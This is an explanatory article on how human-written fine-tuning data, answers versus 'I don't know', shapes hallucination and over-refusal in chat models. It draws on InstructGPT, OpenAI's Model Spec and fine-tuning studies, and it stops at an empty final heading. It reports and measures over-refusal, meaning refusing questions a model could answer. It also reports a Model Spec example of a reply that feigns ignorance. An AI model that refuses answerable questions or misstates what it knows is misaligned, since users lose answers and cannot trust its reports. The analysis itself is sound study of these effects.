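# Answers and "I don't know" responses in human-written training data, and their effect on model honesty

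## What does an annotator have to decide, and what have annotators been told?

An AI chat assistant such as ChatGPT begins as a *base model*, a language model trained only to predict text. Developers then train it further to reproduce example replies to example prompts, a step called *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). The people who write or grade these examples are *annotators*, and the example reply to a given question is the *target response*. For a factual question, an annotator can write a target response that gives the answer or one that says "I don't know". Over thousands of questions, these choices affect how often the finished assistant *hallucinates* (presents a false statement as fact) and how often it fails to answer a question it could have answered.

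Suppose an annotator has to write a target response to the question "In which year did the French composer Louise Farrenc die?" The response could be "Louise Farrenc died in 1875" or "I don't know when Louise Farrenc died." An annotator with an encyclopedia can confirm the year within a minute, and so would usually give it. But the annotator can't look up whether the model already has the date. If it does, the answer trains it to give information it has, while "I don't know" trains it to withhold that information. If it doesn't, "I don't know" is accurate, and the answer may teach the model to produce a plausible year whether or not it has the date.

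### Whose knowledge counts

An annotator counts as knowing an answer here if they can establish it in the time the job allows, including by searching. Researchers usually judge whether a model knows an answer from its behaviour. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) ask a model the same question several times and measure the share of correct replies. In their example, the question is about the dwarf who is a chief character in *The Lord of the Rings*, and three out of ten replies are correct (Gimli). Whether that makes it a *known question* depends on the threshold, which each study sets for itself.

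They tested questions instead of trying to list the facts a model holds because developers seldom disclose what text a model was trained on, and because a model that has fitted its training text perfectly may still fail to use a fact when asked for it.

There are four cases, depending on whether the annotator knows the answer and whether the model does. The examples are invented, except the one about Canberra.

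| Annotator | Model | Example question | What the annotator will probably write | Honest reply for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows | Knows | What is the capital of Australia? | "Canberra." | "Canberra." |
| Knows | Does not know | What year is on the plaque in the annotator's home village? (No website mentions it.) | The year | "I don't know." |
| Does not know | Knows | What does a fault code on a 1998 dishwasher mean? (Only a defunct forum explained it, but the base model trained on a copy.) | "I don't know." | The explanation |
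| Does not know | Does not know | What did a loaf cost in the village shop in March 1931? (The ledger is in somebody's attic.) | "I don't know." | "I don't know." |

An annotator's own knowledge limits what they can write, but if the aim is an honest model, only the model's knowledge should determine what they write. This is why the plaque and dishwasher examples go wrong. The plaque is probably the more common kind of mistake, because annotators can search and most questions people think to ask have an answer somewhere. A question can also move from one row to another without being edited. A large model may have learned Farrenc's date when a small one has not, and a dataset that annotators wrote for one may later train the other.

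### Unanswerable questions and safety refusals

Some questions have no answer as posed. An annotator can decide on the right target response to these *unanswerable questions* from the question and the facts, without any idea of what the model knows. For example, "How old is my sister?" lacks necessary information, and "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" has a false premise. OpenAI used the second as an example for the annotators who evaluated InstructGPT, its 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. It told them that a reply should refute the premise, and that "It's not totally clear" was the wrong thing to write.

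This makes such questions a convenient but slightly risky source of "I don't know" examples. An annotator could fill a dataset with them and never include a question like the one about Farrenc, which has an answer that the model may or may not have. One of OpenAI's sample prompts for InstructGPT has the same gap. It describes a question-answering bot that gives true answers to sensible questions and replies "Unknown" to any that is "nonsense, trickery, or has no clear answer", but it doesn't cover sensible questions whose answers the bot lacks.

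Here, a *refusal* is a reply that declines to answer for lack of knowledge, which many papers call abstention. A *safety refusal* declines because answering could do harm. The two can be worded almost identically ("I'm not able to help with that"), but they call for different judgements. Yang and colleagues distinguish them by who sets the boundary. People decide what counts as harmful, so an annotator can judge a reply by reading it. The boundary between known and unknown depends on the particular model, and an annotator can't find it by reading the question or the reply.

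Developers sometimes deliberately have a model present a refusal as ignorance. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes a case in which a user probes for confirmation that certain chemicals combine into a weapon. The approved reply begins "I'm not aware of any such applications", which OpenAI labels a lie of omission. OpenAI reasons that an open refusal would confirm the user's guess, and it expects such prompts to be extremely rare in normal use. Still, a model that learns this example learns to claim ignorance of something it may know, whereas the same phrase in reply to a question about a composer should mean that the model doesn't know the answer.

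### Honesty, coverage and risk

Yang and colleagues take their definition of honesty from the *Analects* of Confucius: an honest model answers the questions it knows and admits to those it does not. They also write it as a formula. Let $k(x)$ be $1$ if the model knows the answer to question $x$ and $-1$ if it does not. Let $c(x,y)$ be $1$ if the reply $y$ is correct, $0$ if it is wrong and $-1$ if it is some form of "I don't know". The reply counts as honest when

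$$k(x)\cdot c(x,y)=1.$$

A correct answer to a known question passes, and so does "I don't know" in reply to an unknown one, because $(-1)\cdot(-1)=1$. A wrong answer gives $0$ and always fails. A correct answer to an unknown question, such as a lucky guess, gives $-1$ and also fails. This definition of honesty is narrower than the everyday one, under which someone who sincerely believes a falsehood is honest but mistaken.

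To see how researchers measure the result, suppose that a model reliably answers 60 out of 100 questions when tested, and gets the other 40 wrong. Some training then teaches it to refuse, and it now behaves like this:

| | Model answers | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 60 known questions | 54 right | 6 over-refused |
| 40 unknown questions | 14 wrong | 26 rightly refused |

*Over-refusal* means refusing a question the model would have answered correctly. *Coverage* is the share of questions the model answers, here 68 out of 100. *Risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong, here 14 out of 68, or about 21%. Before the training, coverage was 100% and risk was 40%.

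Neither coverage nor risk means much alone. A model that refused 32 questions at random would also have 68% coverage, but it would refuse known and unknown questions in equal proportion, so its risk would stay at about 40%. The drop to 21% is evidence that the trained model mostly refused questions it would have got wrong. But its correct answers also fell from 60 to 54, so it would score lower than before on a test that counts only correct answers.

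Over-refusal is also harder to detect than error. Anyone with the facts can spot a wrong answer, but "I don't know" looks the same whether or not the model could have answered correctly. To tell the six over-refusals from the 26 appropriate refusals, a researcher has to find out what the model would have answered, for example by testing the version from before the training.

Yang and colleagues base their scores on that before-and-after comparison. Their *prudence score* is, roughly, the share of unknown questions that the model now refuses, which is 26 out of 40 here, or 65%. Their *over-conservativeness score* is the share of previously correct answers that have turned into refusals, which is 6 out of 60, or 10%. The *honesty score* is the average of the prudence score and 100% minus the over-conservativeness score, or 77.5%. A model that answers everything and a model that refuses everything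 both get 50%. The score therefore gives the two failures equal weight, which a developer of medical software might well dispute.

### Instructions that depend on what is true

Most of what developers have told annotators about factual questions concerns the facts, and an annotator could follow it without having met the model.

While annotators were producing InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI asked them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The earlier instruction gave annotators little reason to write "I don't know", which is about the least helpful reply a person can give. Annotators also wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts in the SFT training set, and people who make up a question usually know the answer or where to find it. Both the instruction and the source of the prompts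 would make answers more common in the data, but OpenAI did not report how many target responses admitted ignorance.

The evaluation instructions define truthfulness in terms of accuracy. An output should contain no clearly false information about the world, and a summary should contain only details found in the source text. OpenAI said it was looking into refusals as a way to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness over helpfulness during training. It expected that different applications would need different settings, and it worried that models might over-generalise and refuse innocuous requests.

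The German non-profit LAION ran OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chat assistant, and its *Guidelines* set the rules for contributors. Contributors who wrote replies were to present only information that credible sources support, warn the user about anything unverified, and not "dodge a question" unless answering broke another rule. Contributors who graded replies were to research the facts and skip any reply whose accuracy they could not determine, so the data is missing those grades instead of recording them as "I don't know".

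LAION wanted replies on medicine, law and other high-risk topics to warn that a language model is prone to giving incorrect information. Because this warning depends on the topic, a model that learns to give it will attach it to correct dosages as well as made-up ones.

LAION also asked prompt writers to mix straightforward questions with "questions without a clear answer". These would have brought some expressions of doubt into the data, but the doubt would have been about the world, and even a well-informed annotator would share it.

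The only explicit mention of admitting ignorance comes in LAION's rules for ranking several replies to one prompt. A reply that admits to not knowing goes below a factually correct one and above a factually incorrect one. The first draft of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) has a finer version of the same order:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
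5. a confident wrong answer

An annotator can apply this ranking by checking the facts, without knowing what the model knows. Its effect depends on the annotator's job. When annotators rank replies that the model produced, preferring "I don't know" to a false answer penalizes mistakes the model actually made. Annotators who write the target response can nearly always find the right answer with a search engine. Since the ranking puts a confident right answer first, they have almost no reason to write "I don't know". They would write "1875" even for a model that has never come across Farrenc.

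The order also leaves open how sure a model should be before it answers. Say that a right answer is worth 1 point, no answer 0, and a wrong answer costs $c$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ gains on average $p-(1-p)c$ by answering, so answering pays only when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If "I don't know" scores zero and a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer loses three times as many points, the threshold is 75%. Both scoring schemes rank a right answer above "I don't know" and "I don't know" above a wrong answer, so two annotators who follow that ranking could still disagree about a large share of borderline questions.

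### Instructions that depend on the model

A few instructions require the annotator to think about what information the assistant has. The simplest is LAION's rule against supplying information "inaccessible to the assistant, such as the current weather". An annotator can look out of the window and write a true reply about the rain. LAION forbids this because an assistant trained on the reply has no way to check the weather and would have to invent it. The same reasoning would apply to the plaque in the village. The weather is an easy case because the annotator can tell from the kind of question alone that the assistant can't know the answer. LAION gave no rule for facts that a model might or might not have learned from its training text.

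OpenAI meant the 2024 draft partly as guidelines for data labellers (annotators) who create data for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people's judgements of replies steer further training. OpenAI had not yet used the draft in that form, though parts of it came from documentation that it had used. Under the draft, the assistant should express uncertainty when a question goes beyond its "knowledge or reasoning abilities". OpenAI suggests "I don't know" when the assistant has no leading guess, and "I think" or "It might be" when it has a leading guess with a decent chance of being wrong. To write such a reply correctly, an annotator has to know whether the model has a leading guess and how good that guess is, but the draft gives no procedure for finding out.

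The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* spells out a pair of examples that show what OpenAI had in mind. An MD5 hash is a string of 32 characters that a standard formula produces from any piece of text. The assistant may give the hash of "hello" when asked, because that string appears in programming tutorials all over the web and the model has memorised it. If the user asks for the hash of "gremlin", the assistant should say that it is not sure and recommend a tool that computes hashes. An annotator with such a tool could get either hash in a second, so the approved replies differ only because of what the model is likely to have memorised, a point that none of the other instructions makes as clearly.

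Even so, the annotator is inferring what the model knows from how common a string is on the web. This works well for "hello" and "gremlin", which are at opposite extremes of frequency, but much less well for the year of a minor composer's death.

OpenAI also marks some refusals as faults. An assistant that tries a hard competition math problem, fails and says so is marked as having only "minor issues", but answering "This question is too hard for me" is a violation. It is also a violation to answer a question about a company's takeover plans by saying only that the reasons are hard to know, when the assistant could have said what reports suggest.

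The 2025 version keeps the five-step ranking and adds a rule of thumb that the assistant should mention uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. It also lists causes of uncertainty. Annotators can recognize some of these from the question itself: ambiguous wording, matters that nobody can settle, and predictions about the future. To judge whether information is outdated, they need to know when the model's training text ends, which the developer can tell them. The remaining cause is gaps in the model's knowledge or reasoning, which somebody has to test the model to find.

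A search tool puts an assistant in nearly the same position as the annotator, at least for facts that are online. When a user asks for the population of Paraguay, OpenAI's approved reply uses a web search, and a reply that gives an old census figure as current is a violation. But the assistant still has to recognise that its memory is not good enough before it searches, and many assistants have no search tool.

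OpenAI has revised the document several times since. An August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a larger reorganisation around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of these values is honesty and transparency. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that under the new framework, models should be transparent about what they know and do not know. The blogger thezvi compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the two similar in philosophy and in practice.

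OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as an account of the behaviour the company wants, which deliberately leaves out how to train a model to behave that way. It lists calibrated expression of uncertainty, meaning that the assistant's stated confidence matches how often it is right, among the aspects of behaviour that often require different techniques and fail in different ways.

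## Why might a correct answer teach a model to guess?

A true answer such as "Louise Farrenc died in 1875" might still teach a model to write falsehoods. The example pairs a question about a composer with a confident year, and the model may repeat that pattern for other composers even when it doesn't know the year.

### Imitating someone who knows more

The AI researcher Leo Gao set out the argument in 2021. He wrote about *behaviour cloning*, the general name for training a system to reproduce what human experts did, of which SFT is one case. The expert often acts on information that the model doesn't have. Call this hidden information $h$. The expert's reply $x$ depends on $h$, but the model has to predict $x$ without it, so the best it can do is to average over the values that $h$ might have:

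$$P(x)=\sum_h P(x\mid h)\,P(h).$$

Here $P(h)$ is how plausible each value of $h$ is given what the model has learned, and $P(x\mid h)$ is the probability that someone who had seen that value would write $x$. Drawing a reply from $P(x)$ is equivalent to picking a value of $h$ at random, weighted by plausibility, and then replying as if one had seen it.

For Farrenc, $h$ is the year of her death given in the encyclopedia. Suppose the model can only narrow it down to 50 equally likely years. An annotator who has looked it up writes one year without hedging, so the model gives each of 50 confident sentences a probability of 2%. That is a sensible forecast of what the annotator will write. But when the model outputs one of these sentences, it expresses false confidence, because the sentence contains no doubt and has a 98% chance of being wrong. The model gives "I don't know" a probability close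 to zero because annotators rarely write it about facts they can look up.

A model that imitates someone less informed has the opposite problem, because it has to discard some of its information to match the human's reply. Gao's example is an assistant that can ask questions before it acts. The assistant asks too few questions when it imitates a human who knows more than it does. If the human knows less, it asks for information it doesn't need, then ignores it and decides as badly as the human would. Gao thought this second error less dangerous, though it could lead people to underestimate the model. A single model could make both errors in different subjects.

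The person and the model can also differ in ability. Suppose using a calculator takes a little effort, so a person who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses one. A model that copies this person but is worse at arithmetic will use the calculator too rarely, even though both are given the same sums.

In principle, annotators could put everything they know into the prompt. Gao considered this impractical because people leave so much implicit. He also pointed out that if an annotator forgets something, the model fills the gap with a guess and gives no sign that it is guessing.

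### The *Solo* example

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he compared a language model to a graph of facts from its original training text, and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads facts off the graph. If an example gives "Sci-Fi" as the genre of *Star Wars*, the model probably has that fact and learns to output it. If an example gives *Solo* as the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the graph doesn't contain that film, the model learns to answer without having the fact.

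Schulman also described the opposite error, in which a model learns to withhold information. The Decoder attributes this to training on incorrect answers. That description would also fit a training example that answers "I don't know" to a question about a film the model could have named.

He thought that models can estimate whether they know the answer, at least for simple questions. Without this ability, a model would have nothing to base its refusals on, however well annotators chose their replies. If a model has the ability, annotators who ignore what it knows do not train it to use that ability.

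The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg wrote up the talk and narrowed the claim. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, separates three kinds of request:

- **Text-grounded:** the user supplies a text and asks for a summary, a translation or an answer drawn from it.
- **Knowledge-seeking:** the user wants a true answer from what the model has learned, such as the common causes of flu.
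- **Creative:** the user wants a story or something else invented.

Goldberg applies the argument only to knowledge-seeking requests. If the model already knows the answer in a training example, the example reinforces a good habit. If it doesn't, it may memorise that one question and answer, which is harmless but doesn't help with other questions. Or it may generalise and learn to make things up. Developers want generalisation, since users will mostly ask questions that are not in the training data.

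Annotators could instead write "I don't know" for every question on certain topics, such as people. Goldberg calls this a very weak proxy, because the model would learn to recognise the topic rather than the limits of its own knowledge.

He says that the argument "provably holds", which is too strong. Replies chosen without regard to what the model knows don't show it when to answer. But a real model might memorise an unfamiliar answer, learn to guess, or do some of each. Finding out which takes experiments, and the result may vary with the model and the training.

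### A worked example

Suppose annotators write "I don't know" for 20 of 100 questions, and the model can correctly answer 60 of them. If the annotators' refusals are unrelated to which questions the model can correctly answer, and the model learns only how often to refuse, it will refuse 20% of the questions it can correctly answer and 20% of those it can't.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Over-refusals | Right refusals |
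|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Model learns the annotators' rate | 48 | 32 | 12 | 8 |
| Target responses match the model's knowledge | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The refusals in the middle row do more harm than good. They prevent eight wrong answers but also 12 right ones, and risk stays at 40% (32 wrong out of 80 answers). On Yang and colleagues' honesty score, the model would get 50%, the same as if it had answered everything.

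The least realistic assumption is that the annotators' refusals are unrelated to the model's knowledge, since questions that are obscure to the annotators tend to be obscure to the model too. If 15 of the annotators' 20 refusals fell on questions that the model didn't know, and the model reproduced that pattern, it would get 55 right and 25 wrong. If all 20 did, it would get 60 right and 20 wrong. But there are 40 questions the model doesn't know, so it would still get at least 20 wrong unless it refused more often than the annotators.

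Letting annotators use a search engine leaves few refusals, but those that remain are more likely to be right, because what an annotator can't find online is probably missing from the model's training text as well. If annotators with a search engine write "I don't know" for only two questions in 100, then even if both refusals are in the right place, 38 wrong answers remain.

The result also depends on how software turns the model's probabilities into text. The figures in the table apply when the software draws replies in proportion to their probability. Suppose instead that it always printed the most likely reply, and that every reply was either a bare year or "I don't know". For an unknown date, the 80% chance of answering would be split among 50 years at 1.6% each, so the software would print "I don't know", which has a probability of 20%. For a known date, it would print the right year,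 which has a probability of 80%. The model would separate known dates from unknown ones perfectly, even though the annotators had ignored the difference.

Unfortunately, this mostly stops working when the replies are full sentences, because a language model writes a reply one piece at a time. The first word has an 80% chance of being "Louise" and a 20% chance of being "I", so software that always takes the most likely next word would start with "Louise". That commits the model to giving a year before it has to choose one, so it would never refuse.

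The example also treats knowledge as all or nothing and counts every guess as wrong. If one guess in ten were right, about three of the 32 wrong answers would be correct, which would hardly change the overall result.

### Copying a stronger model

Developers often save money by training a weaker model on a stronger model's replies instead of an annotator's. Stanford's Alpaca, trained on an OpenAI model's output, made this popular in 2023. The weaker model again imitates something that knows more than it does. In his talk, Schulman predicted that a small network trained on ChatGPT's replies would learn to follow instructions and also to hallucinate more often. Goldberg adds that the weaker model may learn to refuse questions that it could have answered but the stronger model could not.

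This would happen even if the stronger model were perfectly honest. Suppose it correctly answers 80 out of 100 questions and refuses the other 20, and the weaker model can answer 60 of the same 80. The weaker model is then trained on confident answers to 20 questions it can't answer. Even if it learns to refuse exactly the 20 questions the stronger model refused, it will probably guess at the 20 that only the stronger model can answer. If someone uses the same replies to train a model that can answer only 30 of the 80, there will be 50 such questions.

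Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to imitate ChatGPT's replies to a broad range of prompts. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's outputs as good as or better than ChatGPT's. But the imitation models were no more accurate than the base model on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and in some cases their accuracy fell as the researchers added more data.

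One prompt asked how actor-critic, a reinforcement learning technique, improves on an older one called REINFORCE. ChatGPT and the imitation model both replied with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the imitation model's was completely wrong. This is what we would expect if a model picks up the form of an expert's reply without the knowledge behind it. It doesn't prove that imitation made the model guess more, because an accuracy score doesn't distinguish wrong answers from refusals, and the base model might have given a less polished wrong answer to the same question.

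*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examines how such copying fails in more recent models. It looks at questions where the weaker model's majority answer over repeated attempts was right before training on the stronger model's output and wrong afterward. Fluent factual errors were most common on questions that depend on recalling facts, where extra computation can't supply a fact the model lacks. Often at least one of 16 attempts was right even though the majority answer was wrong.

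The study attributes these errors to overconfidence that the stronger model acquired in its own reinforcement learning and passed on. This cause differs somewhat from the one Goldberg describes, because here the teacher itself is overconfident. The effects of the two causes can add up, and making the teacher more honest would remove only one of them.

### Did InstructGPT's fine-tuning reduce hallucination?

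A reader of Goldberg's post, eminorhan, called its case against SFT "very handwavy and unconvincing" and objected that OpenAI's own results contradict it. A figure in the InstructGPT paper shows that the model trained only with SFT hallucinated less than both the base model and the versions further trained with reinforcement learning.

The reader was right about the figure. OpenAI's January 2022 announcement of InstructGPT, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, gives hallucination rates of 41.4% for the base model GPT-3, 7.8% after supervised fine-tuning, and 17.2% for InstructGPT, which also had reinforcement learning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper itself, gives 21% for InstructGPT, but the three models rank in the same order.

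However, these rates cover only closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a text or answering questions about it, where a hallucination means a detail that isn't in the text. The annotator and the model work from the same text, so the annotator has no hidden knowledge for the model to imitate. Goldberg had excluded these tasks and said that supervised training works very well for them.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested their models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 short questions that the model has to answer from memory, many of which invite a popular misconception, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. The TruthfulQA rows below are for the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, and use the paper's standard question-and-answer prompt.

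| | Text supplied? | GPT-3 | After SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up details, all model sizes pooled | Yes | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Untrue replies on TruthfulQA | No | 71.6% | 48.5% | 28.8% |
| True and informative replies on TruthfulQA | No | 25.1% | 27.1% | 68.9% |

InstructGPT does better than the SFT model when answering from memory, and worse when given a text. But TruthfulQA also gives the objection somewhat better support than the figure did, because SFT cut untrue replies from 71.6% to 48.5% even though the model had no text to draw on. Nearly all of this gain came from true but uninformative replies. The SFT model had apparently learned to evade questions as well as answer them, which a simple explanation based on confident annotators wouldn't predict.

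TruthfulQA doesn't test the argument directly either. A model can fail it by repeating a myth that is common on the web, and the questions were not chosen according to what GPT-3 knew. For a direct test, a researcher would first need to sort the training questions by whether the model already knows the answers.

Another reader, tomatopuree, replied to eminorhan that the figure pools three model sizes. According to this reader, the paper's separate graphs show that SFT hallucinated less than InstructGPT only at 175 billion parameters, and by a modest margin. This is hard to reconcile with the pooled rates of 7.8% and 17.2%. If the reader is right, a gap that wide would require the pooled SFT and InstructGPT samples to contain the three sizes in very different proportions.

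The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The SFT model in the figure went through the annotators' examples 16 times. InstructGPT started from a different SFT model, which had gone through them twice, with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in. During training, annotators also prioritized helpfulness over truthfulness, so reinforcement learning may have rewarded plausible extra details.

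The objection therefore refutes the general claim that SFT makes models hallucinate. SFT made them hallucinate much less when they worked from supplied texts. The objection leaves open what happens when annotators know a fact that the model lacks.

### Can fine-tuning simply teach the missing fact?

KastanDay, another reader of Goldberg's post, thought the argument held only if fine-tuning changes the last few layers and leaves the model's stored facts unchanged. If fine-tuning updates every weight, it can add *Solo* to the graph. Fine-tuning would then be much like the original training on web text, which, KastanDay wrote, everyone agrees doesn't teach a model to lie. A reader called rama100 agreed that developers want training to make "Solo" more probable next time.

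Training can teach the model the answer to the question in the example, and Goldberg says that the model may memorise that question and answer. But knowing the title of the Han Solo film doesn't help it answer what year Farrenc died. Practice on some sums can teach a method that works on others, whereas most facts about people, places and films have to be learned one at a time, and no set of examples will cover everything users ask.

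Comparing fine-tuning with the original training doesn't support the objection much. Gao regarded the original training as behaviour cloning on a larger scale, since the people who wrote the web's text also knew things that the model didn't, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 were already making up facts. The original training does have far more text to learn facts from. InstructGPT's fine-tuning used less than 2% of the computation and data of its original training, and OpenAI said this limited how well fine-tuning could teach new capabilities.

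*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) compares full fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. The study finds that LoRA mostly teaches style, so the model keeps answering from facts it already had, and it suggests LoRA as one way to reduce hallucination. KastanDay's reasoning implies instead that full fine-tuning should be the safer of the two. The study offers some support for the objection, because it reports that full fine-tuning may add knowledge with a much larger dataset of 326,000 examples.

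In the same study, shortening the example replies while keeping them accurate produced a model that answered in less depth but was more factual and more helpful than one trained on the original replies. The study recommends matching the depth of each reply to the model's existing knowledge, which annotators would have to determine.

Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions. Training on these significantly improved accuracy on the test, while training on a broad set of ChatGPT replies had not. ChatGPT's questions were new ones, modelled on only ten from the benchmark, so much of the gain may come from learning to give the short answer that the test accepts, using facts the model already had, rather than from learning missing facts.

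The same example can also lead a model both to memorise *Solo* and to name a film more readily when it hasn't learned the answer. Lin, Luyu Gao and colleagues (2024) found that training on new knowledge or unfamiliar texts can encourage hallucination, so full fine-tuning doesn't reliably avoid the problem.

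## What happens when the training answers go beyond what the model knows?

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tests the imitation argument directly. The researchers sorted more than 80,000 questions by what the model already knew, using a method that several later studies reuse. The model was PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, and the questions came from EntityQuestions, a set of short factual questions that other researchers had generated from the public database Wikidata.

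### Four grades of knowledge

Their test, SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), puts each question to the base model in ten prompts, each of which opens with four solved questions of the same kind. For every prompt, the researchers collected one reply made by always taking the most likely next word, and 16 replies drawn partly at random. That gives 170 replies per question, which they used to sort the questions into four grades:

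| Grade | Ten most-likely replies | 160 random draws | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All right | Not needed | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some right | Not needed | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None right | At least one right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
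| Unknown | None right | None right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The Unknown grade is strict, because a single correct reply out of 170 is enough for a fact to count as known. It also proved reliable, since the models answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly after fine-tuning on other facts.

When asked about Benedict, the base model gave the answers Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. It could apparently place Benedict only somewhere in the United States.

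### Varying the share of unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues built training sets of 6,142 questions each and varied the share of Unknown questions from none to all. Every training answer was correct. They trained for 50 epochs (passes through the training set), by which point the model reproduced every training answer. They also recorded the model at the epoch when it was most accurate on a separate set of questions, usually between the fifth and the tenth. The final test questions were about people and places that didn't appear in training.

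Accuracy fell as the share of Unknown questions rose. The model could have done worse because it had fewer useful examples, so the researchers deleted the Unknown questions and retrained on the rest. At the best epoch, the deletion made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, models trained with the Unknown questions were clearly less accurate than models trained without them, and the gap widened as the share of Unknown questions rose.

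The timing follows from how slowly the model learned. At its best epoch, it had picked up most of the known answers but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. The damage came later, as it memorised the rest. A simple equation fits the results well:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)}\approx 36.9+7.3K-8.3U$$

Here $K$ and $U$ are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a fraction of the training set. By this equation, a model that has learned every example in its training set would score 44.2% if all of them were known and 28.6% if all were unknown.

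The model trained only on Unknown questions also lost facts it had previously learned well. Its accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at the best epoch to 55.8% after 50 epochs.

The effect also appeared on types of question that were not in the training data, though it was less than half as strong. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are made the model worse at naming the founders of companies. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general behaviour of giving answers that were not based on its earlier knowledge.

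Stopping training early would avoid most of this harm. But an assistant learns many tasks at once, and Gekhman and colleagues point out that each may have a different best stopping point.

Limiting the training data to facts the model always gets right isn't ideal either. Training only on HighlyKnown questions gave 40.5% accuracy at the best epoch, compared with 43.6% for training only on MaybeKnown questions. Nearly all of the difference came from facts the model recalled less reliably, which suggests that training on such facts helps it recall others like them.

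They also tried replacing the answers to Unknown questions with "I don't know", in a training set that was half Known and half Unknown:

| Target response to Unknown questions | Epoch | Coverage | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | Best | 100% | 43.0% |
| The correct answer | 50 | 100% | 38.8% |
| "I don't know" | Best | 58.7% | 61.8% |
| "I don't know" | 50 | 55.6% | 61.8% |

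With the refusals, accuracy no longer declined with further training. Risk at the best epoch fell from 57% to about 38%, but the model also gave about seven fewer right answers per 100 questions. It answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, which is roughly 36 right answers per 100, down from 43.

These results all come from one model that gave answers a few words long. Longer replies mix claims the model knows with claims it doesn't, and *Stick to What You Know* (2026) varies the share of known claims in them.

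### What models imitate when they don't know

Gekhman and colleagues measured accuracy, which can't show where a wrong answer comes from. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at the replies themselves. Their idea is that a model struggles to learn which answer belongs to which unfamiliar question, but can easily learn what answers to such questions look like in general. Training then pushes it toward a single "blind guess" for all of them:

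$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{(x_i,s_i)\in D_{\text{unf}}}L(P,s_i)$$

$D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the target response to question $x_i$, and $L$ is the error that training is designed to reduce. The guess $P$ is a probability distribution over replies that doesn't depend on the question. In SFT, the distribution with the lowest error gives each target response a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar examples. If 5% of those examples have the answer "1875", this guess gives "1875" a probability of 5%.

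They tested this first on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, with the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. One model trained on examples whose answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The other trained on the same familiar examples, but the answers to its unfamiliar examples were half B and half C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved toward 25% for each letter, and the second model's moved toward half B and half C.

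A second test used TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions. Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each question was by sampling 12 replies from the base model and counting the wrong ones. They then trained three models on the same questions with different target responses:

- **Correct answers throughout:** the model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
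- **"I don't know" for unfamiliar questions:** the model increasingly replied "I don't know" instead.
- **The same number of "I don't know" replies, placed at random:** the model refused about equally often whether or not the question was familiar.

The random placement is a real case of the earlier worked example, in which a model learns only how often annotators refuse. It shows that the number of refusals in the data doesn't determine whether a model refuses when it should.

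The response an annotator writes to an unfamiliar question therefore also affects how the model answers future questions. The correct year for Farrenc gives the model another example of a plausible year to imitate when it doesn't know the answer, while "I don't know" gives it a refusal to imitate instead. If annotators wrote "I don't know" whenever they themselves didn't know the answer, the result would probably fall somewhere between the second and third models.

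The pattern also appeared with a different base model, Mistral 7B, and with reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues gave the model 2 points for a right answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one. The model guessed at unfamiliar questions when they also deducted 3 points for a refusal, but refused to answer when there was no penalty for refusing.

The researchers acknowledge that their account is clearest for entirely unfamiliar questions, whereas many real questions are partly familiar. They also trained each model for one narrow task, so a general assistant might fit this account less closely.

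### Forgetting what the model knew

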